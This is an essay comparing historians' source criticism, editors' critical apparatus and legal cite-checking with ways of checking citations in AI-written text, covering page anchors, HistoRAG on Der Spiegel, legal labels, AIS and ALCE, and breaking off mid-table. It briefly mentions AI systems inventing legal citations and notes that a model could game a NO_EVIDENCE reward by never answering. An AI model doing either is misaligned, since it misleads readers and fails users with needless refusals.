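# Source Criticism and Citation Checking as Models for Verifiable AI Writing

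## How historians, editors and lawyers tie claims to sources

Source criticism is the historian's examination of where a document comes from, what it depends on and how reliable it is. Cite-checking, a practice most developed in American legal publishing, means opening every cited source to confirm that it exists, that the writer has cited it correctly and that it supports the sentence that cites it. Textual editors, who publish works that survive only in imperfect copies, print notes under the text to record what each copy has and what the editor decided. In each case, a reader who doubts a sentence can check the evidence behind it.

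AI systems now write large amounts of cited prose from documents, and their developers need ways to check it, both after it is written and while they train the systems. The older routines of historians, editors and lawyers are an obvious place to look for a model. These routines differ more than their footnotes and citations suggest, because each developed in response to a different kind of mistake.

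### The historian's routine

The classic manual, *Introduction to the Study of History* by the French historians Langlois and Seignobos (1898), treats a document as the last link in a chain that starts with an event. Someone saw the event or heard about it, formed a belief, and wrote that belief down, and copyists passed the writing on. Historians criticize a source by working back along this chain from the document to the event.

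External criticism examines a document as an object to determine who wrote it, where and when. A signature or a title page is only presumptive evidence, as the collector Chasles discovered after the forger Vrain-Lucas supplied him with fake letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene. Historians therefore also look at the handwriting, the language, the set formulas that real charters of the period use, and the latest event the author seems to know about. For example, a poem that survives in an eleventh-century hand cannot be by Saint Bonaventure, who was born in 1221.

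External criticism also examines where the author got the information. Einhard, a ninth-century chronicler, copied passages from the Roman biographer Suetonius, and those passages are not evidence about the ninth century. Three chroniclers may also agree about an event because two of them copied the third. Historians therefore look for source independence, which two sources have when neither takes its information from the other or from a common origin. Two people who watch the same event will not pick the same details and put them in the same order, so when two accounts match in that way, Langlois and Seignobos infer a single observation behind both. Close agreement therefore proves less than loose agreement, and two accounts are most useful when they differ in general but coincide on a few points. Until somebody has shown that the accounts are independent, historians have no right to count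 them as more than one, even if a hundred authors repeat the same observation. Editors in Germany and England marked this kind of borrowing by printing a chronicler's copied passages in smaller type than the original ones.

In internal criticism, historians ask what the author meant, whether they believed it, and whether they were in a position to know. The manual lists questions to help, such as whether the author stood to gain from a false statement, belonged to a party, wanted to look important, or wished to please an audience. Others are whether the author could see what they describe, and whether they wrote it down at once or thirty years later in their memoirs. If the author heard it from someone else, historians ask the same questions about that informant, and about earlier informants as far back as they can be traced. They ask these questions about each statement rather than the document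 as a whole, since a truthful author can still be wrong about a date. A bill of sale, for instance, is broken up into a date, a place, a seller, a buyer, an object and a price. Calling a document "authentic" means that its origin is certain, but people take it to mean that its contents are true.

The result is a set of single statements, each labelled worthless, suspect, probable or of unknown value. Where only one witness reports a fact, the manual allows the historian to write only "Thucydides states". In a specialist study, every fact drawn from documents should carry a reference and an estimate of what the document is worth, though few footnotes, then or now, include the estimate.

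The best-known demonstration of the method is older than the manual. In 1824 Leopold von Ranke, then a schoolteacher and later the dominant historian at the University of Berlin, published an attack on Francesco Guicciardini, whose history of the Italian wars of the early sixteenth century was considered the most reliable account of them. *The Footnote* (Grafton, 1997) describes how Ranke ruled the pages of a notebook into two columns, put extracts from Guicciardini in one and parallel or conflicting accounts in the other, and compared them. He found that Guicciardini had copied other historians even for years when he was an adult, made mistakes about treaties, and written speeches that nobody could show had been delivered. This was a problem for the Genevan historian Sismondi, who had relied heavily on Guicciardini. Ranke counted some of Sismondi's hundreds of footnotes and complained that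 Sismondi had never asked which of the writers he cited had any information of their own, a complaint that would stand even if every reference were accurate.

Ranke wanted readers to take part in the work. He printed a selection of documents with his later history of the Reformation and urged people to read them alongside the text, though he conceded that nobody could print whole archives. Footnotes in this tradition are meant to let readers check the historian's claims. In Grafton's view, however, no number of notes can prove that every statement in the text rests on solid fact. Notes persuade the reader that the historian has done an acceptable amount of work, and they point to the main sources, usually without explaining how the historian got from the source to the interpretation. Ernst Kantorowicz published a life of the emperor Frederick II without notes in 1927 and was criticized for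 leaving out an inconvenient line of a medieval poem. He issued a volume of notes in 1931, but readers still cannot reconstruct how he reasoned about that poem. Historians also sometimes added notes after writing the text, as Ranke did, Grafton told the Princeton alumni magazine in Major (1997), *Anthony Grafton Defends the Footnote*. Such a note can be a good way to test a claim even if it is a poor record of how the writer came to make it.

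### The editor's routine

Editors have to establish what an ancient author wrote before anyone can ask whether it is true. The originals are nearly always lost, and the copies differ. *Critical Apparatus*, a chapter of the Text Encoding Initiative's guidelines for digital editions, uses the first line of Chaucer's Wife of Bath's Prologue as its example. One manuscript has "Experience though noon Auctoritee", another "Experiment thouh noon Auctoritee", and a third "Eryment though none auctorite". Editors call each surviving copy a witness, and each version of the wording a reading.

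An editor first collates the witnesses, or surviving copies, by comparing them word by word and listing every difference. Langlois and Seignobos warn against simply following the copy nearest to hand, the oldest copy or the majority. A sixteenth-century copy of an excellent lost manuscript can be better than a careless one from the twelfth century, and most of the copies may descend from a single faulty one. The editor therefore works out how the copies descend from one another and draws their family tree, called a stemma, using shared errors as evidence. Scribes can independently get a word right, but they will not independently make the same mistakes in the same places, so shared mistakes reveal a common ancestor.

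Suppose five manuscripts, A to E, preserve a lost chronicle. A and B report that forty ships entered the harbour, while C, D and E report fourteen. C, D and E also skip the same line on the next page and mangle the bishop's name in the same way. The editor concludes that their scribes copied the same exemplar (source manuscript), now lost, and labels it x. The three copies therefore count as one witness for "fourteen". If A and B share no errors with each other or with x, they count as two separate witnesses, and the evidence favours forty by two to one, although most of the manuscripts have fourteen. If x had survived, the editor could disregard C, D and E, because they could add only new mistakes. Since x is lost, they are useful only for working out what it contained.

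Editors then record the result in the critical apparatus, the notes at the foot of the page that show which witnesses carry which wording and what the editor decided. In *How to read an app crit* (2022), the blogger Kiwi Hellenist decodes the entry "1/2 helgar] so H; om. R" from Ursula Dronke's edition of the *Vǫluspá*, an Old Norse poem about the beginning and end of the world.

- "1/2" gives the place: stanza 1, line 2.
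- "helgar" is the word that Dronke prints in the text (it means "holy"). The technical name for it is the lemma.
- "]" closes the lemma. Everything after it is evidence about that word.
- "so H" means that manuscript H has the word as printed. H is Hauksbók, from the early fourteenth century.
- "om. R" means that manuscript R omits it. R is the Codex Regius, from about 1270.

Seven or eight marks therefore give the location, the decision, and the evidence for and against it. They also show that Dronke preferred the younger manuscript here. A reader who disagrees can restore R's reading. Queen Mary University of London's *Textual variants* (2017) likewise requires that such notes let the reader work out the reading of every witness. The notation varies between editions. The Harvard classicist Tarrant says that no strict rules govern the form of an apparatus, so he wants each editor to explain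 their principles and stick to them.

Some entries are hard to interpret without the manuscripts' family tree. *Beyond Variants*, by the classicist Damon, begins with an easy one, from the late Roman military writer Vegetius: "3.9.3 perscribam εβ : de- δ". The Greek letters stand for the lost manuscripts from which three families descend. Two of them have *perscribam* and one has *describam*, so the editor takes *perscribam* as the reading of the archetype, the earliest ancestor that can be reconstructed from the surviving copies. A harder case comes from a letter by the fifth-century bishop Sidonius Apollinaris about the river Po at Ravenna. The note is "cetera F : certa cett. codd.", which means that manuscript F has *cetera* ("the rest") and all the other manuscripts have *certa* ("certain"). André Loyen's 1970 edition of the letters prints *cetera*.

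F sits at the end of a long line of descent. For *cetera* to have reached it from the archetype, four scribes on separate branches would each have had to miscopy the word as *certa*, which Damon judges extremely improbable. Much more likely, the archetype already had *certa*, the scribe of F changed it to *cetera*, and Loyen adopted the change as the best available repair to a damaged text. Loyen's note correctly cites a real manuscript, but the word probably does not descend from the author. A reader who doesn't know the manuscripts' family tree can't tell this, and could assume that Loyen trusted one good witness over many bad ones.

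Damon disagrees with the TEI guidelines, which describe individual readings as the crucial elements of an apparatus. She sees an apparatus as a store of arguments about readings, compressed until they look like data. Most digital libraries of classical texts avoid the difficulty by leaving the apparatus out.

### The American lawyer's routine

A court decision binds later courts, so lawyers cite past cases as authority for what the law is, and they need the reader (a judge, or an opponent with every reason to find fault) to reach the right paragraph quickly. Here is an ordinary citation:

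*Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483, 495 (1954).

The names are those of the parties. "U.S." stands for the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions; 347 is the volume and 483 is the page on which the case begins. The year of decision is in parentheses. For a lower court, the parentheses also name the court, which matters because a decision binds some courts but is only persuasive in others. The remaining number, 495, is the pinpoint citation, which gives the exact page that is supposed to support the claim. It saves the reader eleven or twelve pages of searching and prevents the writer from claiming only that the support is somewhere in the decision.

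A lawyer may introduce a case name with a citation signal, a word or phrase that shows how the source relates to the claim. The standard manual, *The Bluebook*, sets fixed meanings for the main signals.

| Signal | How the source bears on the claim |
|---|---|
| none | It states the claim directly, or is the origin of the quoted words |
| *see* | It supports the claim, but the reader must take an obvious step of inference |
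| *see also* | It adds support to sources already cited |
| *cf.* | It supports a different claim, close enough to help by analogy |
| *but see* | It supports the contrary claim |
| *see generally* | It gives useful background |

A lawyer who cites *Brown* with no signal for the sentence "A city may not segregate its public parks by race" makes a mistake, because *Brown* was about schools. Putting *cf.* before the citation corrects this by marking the support as an analogy, but the reader still has to guess what the analogy is. Lawyers therefore add an explanatory parenthetical, a short bracketed statement after the citation of what the case decided, such as "(holding that racial segregation in public schools denies equal protection)". Historians have no system this regular, and they often use "cf." in nearly the opposite way. Grafton reports that experts read it as a quiet notice that the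 cited work takes a different view and is wrong. Software that learned from both literatures would be learning from conflicting uses of the same abbreviation.

Law reviews, the academic journals of American law, are edited by students who check citations by hand. For each article, they obtain a copy of every source, compare quotations letter by letter, check that the citation signal is right, and read the cited page to see whether it supports the sentence. If it does not, they query the author. The work is dull and plentiful. By Grafton's account, the best students at the best schools spend much of their time on it for a year or two.

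Lawyers also check whether a later court has overruled the case they are citing. *Plessy v. Ferguson*, decided in 1896, upheld a law that required separate railway carriages for Black and white passengers. A supporter of segregation could quote the decision accurately, but the Supreme Court overruled it in *Brown*. The 1896 volume can't show this, so lawyers use a citator, a service that records how later decisions have treated a case and whether it is still good law. The two main American citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, put a warning mark beside overruled cases.

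### What changes when a machine does the writing

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, picks one, and repeats. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing. Later, in a stage called reinforcement learning, they score answers the model writes and adjust the numbers again to make high-scoring answers more likely. The information the model retains from any book is spread across those numbers, with no ordinary record of which document each fact came from.

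In retrieval, software searches the web or a private collection for documents relevant to the user's question and adds passages from them to the model's input, where they influence what it writes next. Grounded generation is AI writing that should rest on supplied or retrieved documents and not on the model's memory. But the model can still draw on its memory when it has documents, and it often produces a citation by predicting text, just as it produces the sentence before it. In other systems, a separate program adds the citations after the text is written, roughly as Ranke did.

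Complaints about "bad citations" in such writing run together three failures that call for quite different checks.

A fabricated citation points to a source that does not exist. American courts have penalised lawyers for filing citations that an AI system invented. Detecting one mostly means looking up the volume and page it gives. Only one case begins at page 483 of volume 347 of the United States Reports, for example, and a made-up reference will usually lead to the wrong case or to none.

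In a quotation error, the source is real but does not support the claim, whether or not the writer quotes from it. Human authors also make these errors, and researchers have measured how often. A catalogue search won't reveal them. A person or a program has to read the cited passage and judge whether it supports the claim, and the *Brown* example shows that this judgement can depend on a single signal word.

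A source can also exist, support the claim, and still be wrong, as with *Plessy* and Guicciardini's speeches. Someone who has only the sentence and the cited page cannot detect this failure, because the evidence lies elsewhere, in a later decision, in an older chronicle that the author copied, or in what the author stood to gain. Source criticism and the citator exist to deal with this problem, which pinpoint citations do not address.

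People who want trustworthy AI writing disagree about what to take from these practices. Some think AI systems should adopt the scholarly routines more or less whole, with exact references, labelled relations between source and claim, and an explicit estimate of each source's worth. Others prefer the attribution measures used in language-technology research, which automatically score whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it, and can cover far more citations than a team of law students could. Sceptics distrust both kinds of citation. They argue that human references are often faulty and that a machine can learn to produce convincing ones without having relied on the sources they name.

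## The case for adopting scholarly practice

People who want AI systems to follow scholarly routines point out that a historian's readers can tell which statements come straight from a document, which the historian inferred, which other scholars dispute and which are guesses. Historians mark these differences with small conventions, such as "Thucydides states", *cf.* or "om. R". A language model tends to write all four kinds of statement in the same tone. OER Project (2026), a publisher of free history courses, notes that historians signal uncertainty with footnotes and with "possiblys" and "mights", words that AI answers rarely contain.

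Editors who restore lost letters in a Greek papyrus print them inside square brackets, so readers can tell the surviving text from the editor's conjecture. *Stoicheia* (2026) introduces a model that fills such gaps with plausible Greek, and warns that the result "looks like an edition". Even when a restoration is right, a scholar may adopt it because it reads well, and later scholars may then cite it as though it rested on evidence.

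Many historians think their discipline is well prepared for this problem. In guidelines that OER Project quotes, the American Historical Association's council expects that generative AI may increase the demand for historians' skills. *Using Generative AI in Historical Practice* (Fox, 2026) explains how historians can already use the models to search and analyse sources. In *Academic Citation* (2025), a teaching exercise from the University of Bern, Mähr has students ask a model to summarize an article using only original quotations, then check each quotation's wording and page number and whether it kept its meaning. Mähr tells them that citations guarantee "inspectability", not truth, and that footnotes are also the place for counter-evidence. This modest claim makes the case for scholarly practice easier to defend, because its supporters only have to show that a reader can find out whether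 a cited statement is true.

Textual editors have conventions too, but no settled way to test a machine against them. Pollin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) reviewed experiments on eight editing tasks in *When it was 2024*, from documenting how a text was passed down to translating and summarizing it, and concluded that the field still needs standard protocols for evaluating the results.

### Traceability as a constraint

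*Traceable Scholarship* (Jing, 2026) makes the most demanding version of the argument. Jing worries less about false statements than about text that looks like a finished explanation before anyone has established the evidence for it. Jing therefore proposes treating traceability as a constraint, rather than a feature that developers can drop if it slows the product down. A statement that depends on a source may enter scholarly work only if a reader can trace it to a particular page of a particular edition. Other people must be able to find the passage, compare it with the claim and propose a different reading. Without a page reference, they can't refute the claim because they don't know what to reread.

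Jing wants the support to fit the kind of statement, rather than a footnote on every sentence. The statement that Kant divides humankind into several races in a certain text needs an edition, a page and a note on whether the words are quoted or paraphrased. The statement that Kant's racial theory is in tension with his universal history needs several passages, an explanation of the inference connecting them, and any counter-examples. A statement about what scholars ought to do needs a public argument, since no single page could support it.

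The basic device is the page anchor, a marker in the digital text that records which page each passage came from. Software that converts scans to plain text often discards page numbers, and retrieval software then splits the text into passages that may no longer include any record of their location. Jing's system stores two numbers for each page, its position in the PDF file and the number printed on the paper. In volume 8 of the standard German edition of Kant, the two differ by 11. In the first part of volume 25, PDF page 282 is printed page 127, so a citation that confused the two numbers would be off by 155 pages.

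A further rule, citation-first generation, requires the system to find its evidence before it explains anything. Jing wants to stop researchers from letting a model write a complete explanation and then looking for sources to attach to it. By this standard, Ranke's habit of adding notes afterwards becomes a serious fault if nobody checks that the notes support the text. Another rule requires the system to output the marker NO_EVIDENCE when a search finds nothing, instead of filling the gap from the model's memory. The marker applies only to the documents searched, so evidence may still exist elsewhere.

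Jing sets four levels of compliance. Private reading requires only page anchors. Writing a paper adds edition details and citation-first generation, and publication adds NO_EVIDENCE, human verification and a process log. Libraries and archives must also make their records compatible with established digital standards. Jing answers the objection that AI changes too fast for any such scheme by arguing that the rules apply to the scholarly output, not to particular software. Footnotes, for example, survived the move from hand-set type to automatic numbering.

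Jing tried the system on a dispute about Kant. The scholar Zhang Rulun had argued that Kant's universalism was not really universal, because of what Kant wrote about race and non-European peoples. Over two days in April 2026, Jing searched a 29-volume edition that the software had divided into 12,891 passages. The first two rounds, in Chinese, returned mostly anthropology lectures. Kant's mature essays appeared as a distinct group only in the third round, which used German titles and terms. Jing ranked the essays as the strongest evidence, the lectures as weaker, and scattered remarks on non-Western philosophy as the weakest. After comparing the essays by hand, Jing concluded that the tension is real but that the texts do not establish a systematic exclusion. This supports a weaker form of Zhang's claim, as often happens when source criticism is applied to a bold thesis.

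This is a useful demonstration, but Jing built the system, chose the question and judged the answer. The February abstract of *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) reported that a pilot evaluation on three collections had shown that the approach was feasible. The September version presents only the evaluation's design, which has, for each collection, four questions about where a document discusses something, four about what it says, and two about things it never mentions. Jing also reports that researchers went back to the originals more often when they had page anchors, because checking was easier, but gives no count. That effect would be worth measuring, since page references help only when readers use them.

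### HistoRAG and the Der Spiegel archive

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) report more measurements in *HistoRAG*. At Humboldt University in Berlin, they built parts of the historian's routine into a retrieval system and tested it on 102,189 articles published between 1950 and 1979 in the West German news weekly *Der Spiegel*. They wanted to know how the magazine and its readers had talked about computers and automation.

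An ordinary retrieval system goes straight from a question to a written answer. It turns the question and the passages into lists of numbers, called vectors, which are close together when the texts have related meanings, and picks the passages closest to the question. This works well for looking up a fact, but historians separate finding sources from interpreting them, and HistoRAG gives each task its own screen. On the first, the historian searches by describing part of the archive, such as media coverage of automation and technological unemployment from 1950 to 1970, then reads the results and accepts or rejects them. The historian moves the accepted passages to the second screen and only then asks an interpretive question, such as how views of automation changed.

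HistoRAG also sets a quota of passages for each period. A search covering thirty years might take the twenty most similar passages from each of six five-year windows. Without quotas, the results can come mostly from years when the subject was discussed heavily, or in words close to the query.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades text, then scores each passage from 1 to 10 against criteria the historian wrote. In a study of hopes and fears about computers, a letter from a frightened worker should score higher than an article that only mentions computers. The judge must write its reasons, with evidence from the passage, before it gives a score, so that a historian who disagrees can dispute those reasons.

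The model writes about the accepted sources last, and Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann call the result a *Zwischentext*, or intermediate text. They treat it as a proposal for the historian to test, not a finding.

The clearest result supports quotas. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann ran searches with the computing vocabulary of each decade and kept the fifty most similar passages from each search. When they used words from the 1950s, such as *Elektronenhirn* ("electronic brain"), 48 percent of the results came from that decade, about twice its share of the archive. When they used words from the 1970s, such as *Computer* and *EDV* (electronic data processing), 72 percent came from the 1970s and none from the 1950s. A historian who searched with later terms would miss the years in which the debate began and could not tell from the results that they were missing. Combining all three vocabularies gave a reasonable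 balance by decade, but only 4.2 percent of the results came from 1950 to 1954, which make up 10.9 percent of the archive.

The articles that quotas brought in had a lower average similarity score (0.703) than those they displaced (0.753). Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann accept this because they would rather read a marginal source than miss a relevant one.

They also tested whether similarity is a good stand-in for relevance by comparing the vector similarity of 120 passages from readers' letters with the relevance scores Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them. The rank correlation was 0.275, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation, so one ranking accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the other. For example, a 1956 item called "Rationalisierer raus" ("Rationalizers Out") had one of the lowest similarity scores because it discusses rationalization rather than computers, but Gemini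 gave it 9 out of 10 for its account of workers' fear of automated production.

The correlation does not show that the judge was right. The test included no independent relevance grades from historians, and Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann say that the judge's score is not a ground truth. The scores also fell in narrow ranges, with 87.5 percent of passages getting 8 or more, which probably lowered the correlation. In a separate test, four models ranked 30 letters in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.96, but their scales differed widely. Mistral Large never gave less than 5, even to letters it described as irrelevant. A rule to keep everything scoring 7 or more would select a different set of sources with each model, so Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann recommend using percentiles for comparisons between models.

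Another comparison supports using several kinds of search. A keyword list found 163 readers' letters about computing, and a similarity search with quotas found 134. Only 21 letters appeared in both sets. Of the 113 letters that only the similarity search found, 26 scored at least 7, and their writers often used everyday words such as "unemployment". The other 87 scored lower, so the wider search also left many more letters to sift through.

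All these tests measure retrieval and selection, but not whether the sentences a model then writes follow from the selected sources. To examine that, Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann had models write syntheses of 65 letters and checked some passages by close reading. A quotation from a 1964 letter was accurate, and so was a suspiciously vivid detail about a raised glass in a story from 1955. But the models repeatedly took *Rationalisierung* to mean only automation or technological unemployment. Readers in the 1950s also associated the word with the rationalization movement of the Weimar years, which the historian Shearer described in 1995. The retrieved letters alone could not have supplied that background. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann do not report what share of the sentences was supported, and they have not yet run a user study with practising historians.

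HistoRAG and Jing's system both leave the final judgement to a scholar. They are evidence that historians can work with AI without giving up their routine, and HistoRAG is also evidence that part of the routine changes which sources historians see. Neither is evidence that a model can learn to follow the routine by itself, and training one to do so would take a very large number of labelled examples.

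### Legal citations as ready-made labels

Language-technology researchers who want to train or test a citation-checking program need pairs of claims and sources, each labeled for whether the source supports the claim. Paying people to read the sources and label the pairs is expensive, but American lawyers may already have produced such examples. A lawyer who cites a case links a sentence to a source, often to a single page, and chooses a citation signal that works as a graded label, from direct support to contradiction. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) describes the signal as a gloss on the citation's "valence", and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) treats a whole citation as a structured set of checks, one for each of its parts.

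Lawyers also have a strong reason to cite carefully, because they risk a more direct penalty than most authors in other fields. One court quoted in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* warned that it would disregard citations to cases unless they included pinpoints.

Explanatory parentheticals add a summary by someone with legal training. Software can collect them easily because most begin with a standard word such as "holding", "distinguishing" or "rejecting". CALI, an organisation for computer-assisted legal teaching, announced a talk by a researcher who, while at Stanford, had extracted hundreds of thousands of them from federal cases. Lissner (2022), in *Important Opinions on CourtListener are Now Summarized by the Top Experts*, reported that the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a public database of court decisions, had collected more than a million summaries by judges, covering 370,000 opinions.

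*Strickland v. Washington*, a Supreme Court case about incompetent defence lawyers, had 1,732 of these summaries. In one, a later court explained that a defendant must show "a reasonable probability" that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. Software can take that explanation as the claim, the *Strickland* opinion as the source and "supported" as the label. A developer can also use the other 1,731 summaries to see which points judges cite repeatedly. *VerbCL* (2021) derives similar labels from direct quotation, treating the passages that later courts copy word for word as a summary of what matters in an opinion.

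Citations need sorting before anyone uses them as training labels. Lawyers cite some cases only to record what happened earlier in a dispute, and others for background or contrast. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) therefore uses a program to separate citations that directly support a legal proposition from procedural and secondary ones. Procedural citations made up 11 percent of citations in a collection of court opinions and 4 percent in a collection of lawyers' briefs. A program that treated every citation as support would also learn from these procedural ones.

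A more serious difficulty is that almost all the labels are positive. Lawyers cite cases that help them. The signal *but see* marks a source that contradicts the claim, but no signal marks a source that simply fails to support it, which is the failure a citation checker has to recognize. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, ran into this problem when they built a benchmark, or standard test, from legal parentheticals. They extracted more than 700 from 85 briefs filed in New York's highest court and kept 180 that required some legal reasoning. Even these served only as style examples for a language model, which wrote 849 supported claims about recent decisions. Demir and Canbaz then had the model distort those claims into false or unsupported ones. It might change "affirmed" to "reversed", or add a plausible filing date that does not appear in the decision.

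Court opinions are a large source of good positive examples, with some contrary ones marked by *but see*. Developers still have to create most of the failures themselves, and these may differ from the mistakes that lawyers and models make. Judges' summaries are probably better labels than those in briefs, since lawyers write briefs to win. Lissner calls the judges' summaries "exceptionally accurate" but gives no error rate.

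### From practice to signal and check

Some researchers have built partial equivalents of scholarly apparatus. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that splits an AI answer into claims, pairs each with a claim and a passage in a research paper, and shows omissions and mismatches. Guo and Wei (2026), in *From OCR to Analysis*, record every correction to the text of a scanned document. If a program changes "Madifon" to "Madison", the record gives both versions, the kind of tool that made the change, its confidence and whether a person approved it. A reader can undo the correction, much as a reader of Dronke's edition can restore the reading of the Codex Regius. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell first-hand testimony from a relayed report, which is a small part of what an editor does with a family tree of manuscripts.

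The table pairs such practices with possible uses in training and auditing.

| Scholarly practice | Possible training signal | Possible audit check |
|---|---|---|
| Pinpoint citation or page anchor | Credit if the cited page contains the passage that the claim needs | Open a random sample of cited pages in the named edition |
| Citation signal | Credit if the model's signal matches the one a lawyer chose for the same claim and source | Have a second reader assign signals without seeing the model's, and count overstatements |
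| Explanatory parenthetical | Agreement between the model's summary of a case and judges' summaries | Compare the summary with the opinion itself |
| Critical apparatus | Credit for reporting a disagreement that the supplied sources contain | Search the sources for dissenting accounts that the answer omits |
| Record of corrections | Credit for leaving uncertain wording unchanged or marking the change | Rebuild the original text from the record |
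| Estimate of a source's worth | Credit if the wording is as cautious as an expert's grade for the evidence | List firm statements that rest on one weak source |
| Tracing sources to a common origin | Credit for labelling relayed reports as relayed | Trace sources that agree and count each origin once |
| Citator | Penalty for relying on an overruled case | Look up every cited case on the day of the audit |
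| NO_EVIDENCE | Credit for declining to answer when the documents hold no answer | Insert questions about things that the documents never mention |

Some rows would be much easier to use than others. Software can confirm that a page exists and contains certain words, and an overruled case often has a warning mark. A score for matching a lawyer's signal is reliable only if the lawyer chose well. Grading the worth of a source takes an expert, and tracing sources to a common origin may require documents that neither the model nor the auditor has. Developers also couldn't rely on NO_EVIDENCE alone, because a model could earn full credit by never answering. They would need to include questions that can be answered from the documents, and penalize needless refusals.

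### A paragraph with an apparatus

The *Der Spiegel* letters show what an apparatus would add to AI writing. The following paragraph is invented, but it uses claims and sources that Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann discuss.

> In 1964 Hans Benzinger of Nuremberg complained that *Der Spiegel* was creating a mood of panic about automation. That year West German opinion turned from hope to fear. Workers had already resisted automation in the 1950s, when they protested against *Rationalisierung*.

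The paragraph reads smoothly, and all three sentences sound equally certain. The first reports a letter. The second generalizes from a few letters to a country, and it conflicts with a 2012 study by Annette Schuhmann, who places the rise of anxiety in the late 1970s. The third relies on the narrow meaning of *Rationalisierung* that the models kept assuming. A more careful version would be:

> In 1964, Hans Benzinger of Nuremberg complained that a *Der Spiegel* editorial was creating panic about automation while an interview in the magazine played down the danger (a). Other letters about that year's cover story on automation also express deep anxiety, so opinion may have begun to turn from hope to fear earlier than historians have thought (b). Workers had protested against *Rationalisierung* in the 1950s, though the word also recalled a Weimar-era movement and did not simply mean automation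 (c).

| Note | Source | Passage | Relation to the claim | Dissenting source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Benzinger, letter to *Der Spiegel*, 1964 | "erzeugt praktisch eine Panikstimmung" ("practically creates a mood of panic") | Direct support | None recorded |
| b | Benzinger and other readers, letters on the 1964 cover story | Expressions of existential anxiety about automation | Inference from several letters | *But see* Schuhmann (2012), who treats a 1978 cover predicting catastrophe as typical of the later anxiety |
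| c | "Rationalisierer raus", *Der Spiegel*, 1956 | "Die Rationalisierer müssen raus!" ("The rationalizers must go!") | Direct support for the protest; the meaning of the word is an inference | *But see* Shearer (1995), on the Weimar movement, against equating the word with automation |

A finished apparatus would also give the issue and page for each item from the magazine. Most of the improvement came from having to fill in the last two columns. Reading Benzinger's whole letter showed that he was complaining about a contradiction in the magazine's coverage, and Schuhmann's later date changed a flat statement about 1964 to a "may". The legal signals only partly fit this material because *The Bluebook*'s main ones include none for a generalization from several letters, so note (b) has to explain the relation in words.

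An editor could compress the dispute in note (b) into one line, "1964] so readers' letters; late 1970s Schuhmann", and a specialist would understand it. Other readers, and any software that checks the claim, need the longer form. They also need a clear definition of "None recorded" in note (a), which could mean either that someone searched the archive for a conflicting account and found nothing, or that nobody looked. An auditor would treat the two cases very differently.

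## The case for attribution measures built by language researchers

The notes to the *Der Spiegel* paragraph depended on someone who had read the letters and knew what Schuhmann and Shearer had written about the period. Few AI answers will ever have a reader who knows the sources that well. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) spent 40 days collecting 7,583 of the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. Those summaries alone cited 61,212 pages, and Google reports that more than two billion people see summaries of this kind.

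Many language-technology researchers therefore want a definition of support that people can apply after some training, without knowing the field or having a law review's staff to help them. If ordinary raters can apply it consistently, developers can train software to reproduce their ratings and use it to score every sentence a system writes.

### "According to the source"

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give the usual definition in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a sentence "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "According to the source" in front. One of their examples is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The source, a Wikipedia paragraph, gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, but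 not his age at the time. A reader can work out his age from those dates, so the sentence counts as attributable.

The full definition has four conditions:

- The system supplies one or more passages, P, along with the sentence.
- The sentence is understandable in its context.
- Its meaning, written out in full, is a statement that can stand alone.
- A generic reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P," followed by that statement.

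Spelling out what a sentence means matters most in conversation. If a chatbot replies "He was 25 years old", a reader can't check the reply without knowing who "he" is and which event the user asked about. Rashkin and colleagues also specify the date of the sentence, because the truth of "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on the year.

In their trials, raters first read the answer without the source and decided whether they understood it, because seeing the source might have helped them fill gaps in a badly written answer. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported all the information. An answer failed if it had even one unsupported detail, used misleading wording, or left out important context. Five raters judged each example, and the majority decided. The raters came from a team of nine in Hyderabad with no background in linguistics, and their agreement was moderate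 to high.

This is good evidence that the definition works without scholarly institutions, except for sources that are too hard to understand without expert knowledge. Raters could flag such sources, which removed those examples from their scores. Historians and lawyers most need a careful reader for these sources. Ordinary sources can be hard to judge too. To accept that the *Lord of the Rings* films run for 558 minutes in total, a rater has to add three running times, know that the three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions.

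Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid using AIS to judge whether a source is right, and they expect other measures to deal with the quality of sources. Historians are similarly cautious when they write "Thucydides states," but they go on to ask how Thucydides knew. A sentence that accurately reports one of Guicciardini's invented speeches would pass the AIS test, and nothing in the test would prompt anyone to look further.

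### Recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically because human ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce. A system receives a question, finds relevant 100-word passages in a large collection, and writes an answer with up to three citations per statement. Software splits the answer into sentences, or into items if it is a list. A model called TRUE is then given a sentence and passages, and outputs 1 if the passages imply the sentence and 0 if they do not.

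ALCE turns these outputs into two scores.

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence that has at least one citation and whose cited passages, joined together, support it. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". Otherwise it is 0. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without that passage. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

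An extra citation does not lower the score if it fully supports the sentence, because Gao and colleagues accept that people often cite several sources to be more convincing.

Suppose a system has four short passages about Harrison:

- A: George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943.
- B: Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968.
- C: Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles.
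- D: Harrison died on 29 November 2001.

It writes three sentences with four citations.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
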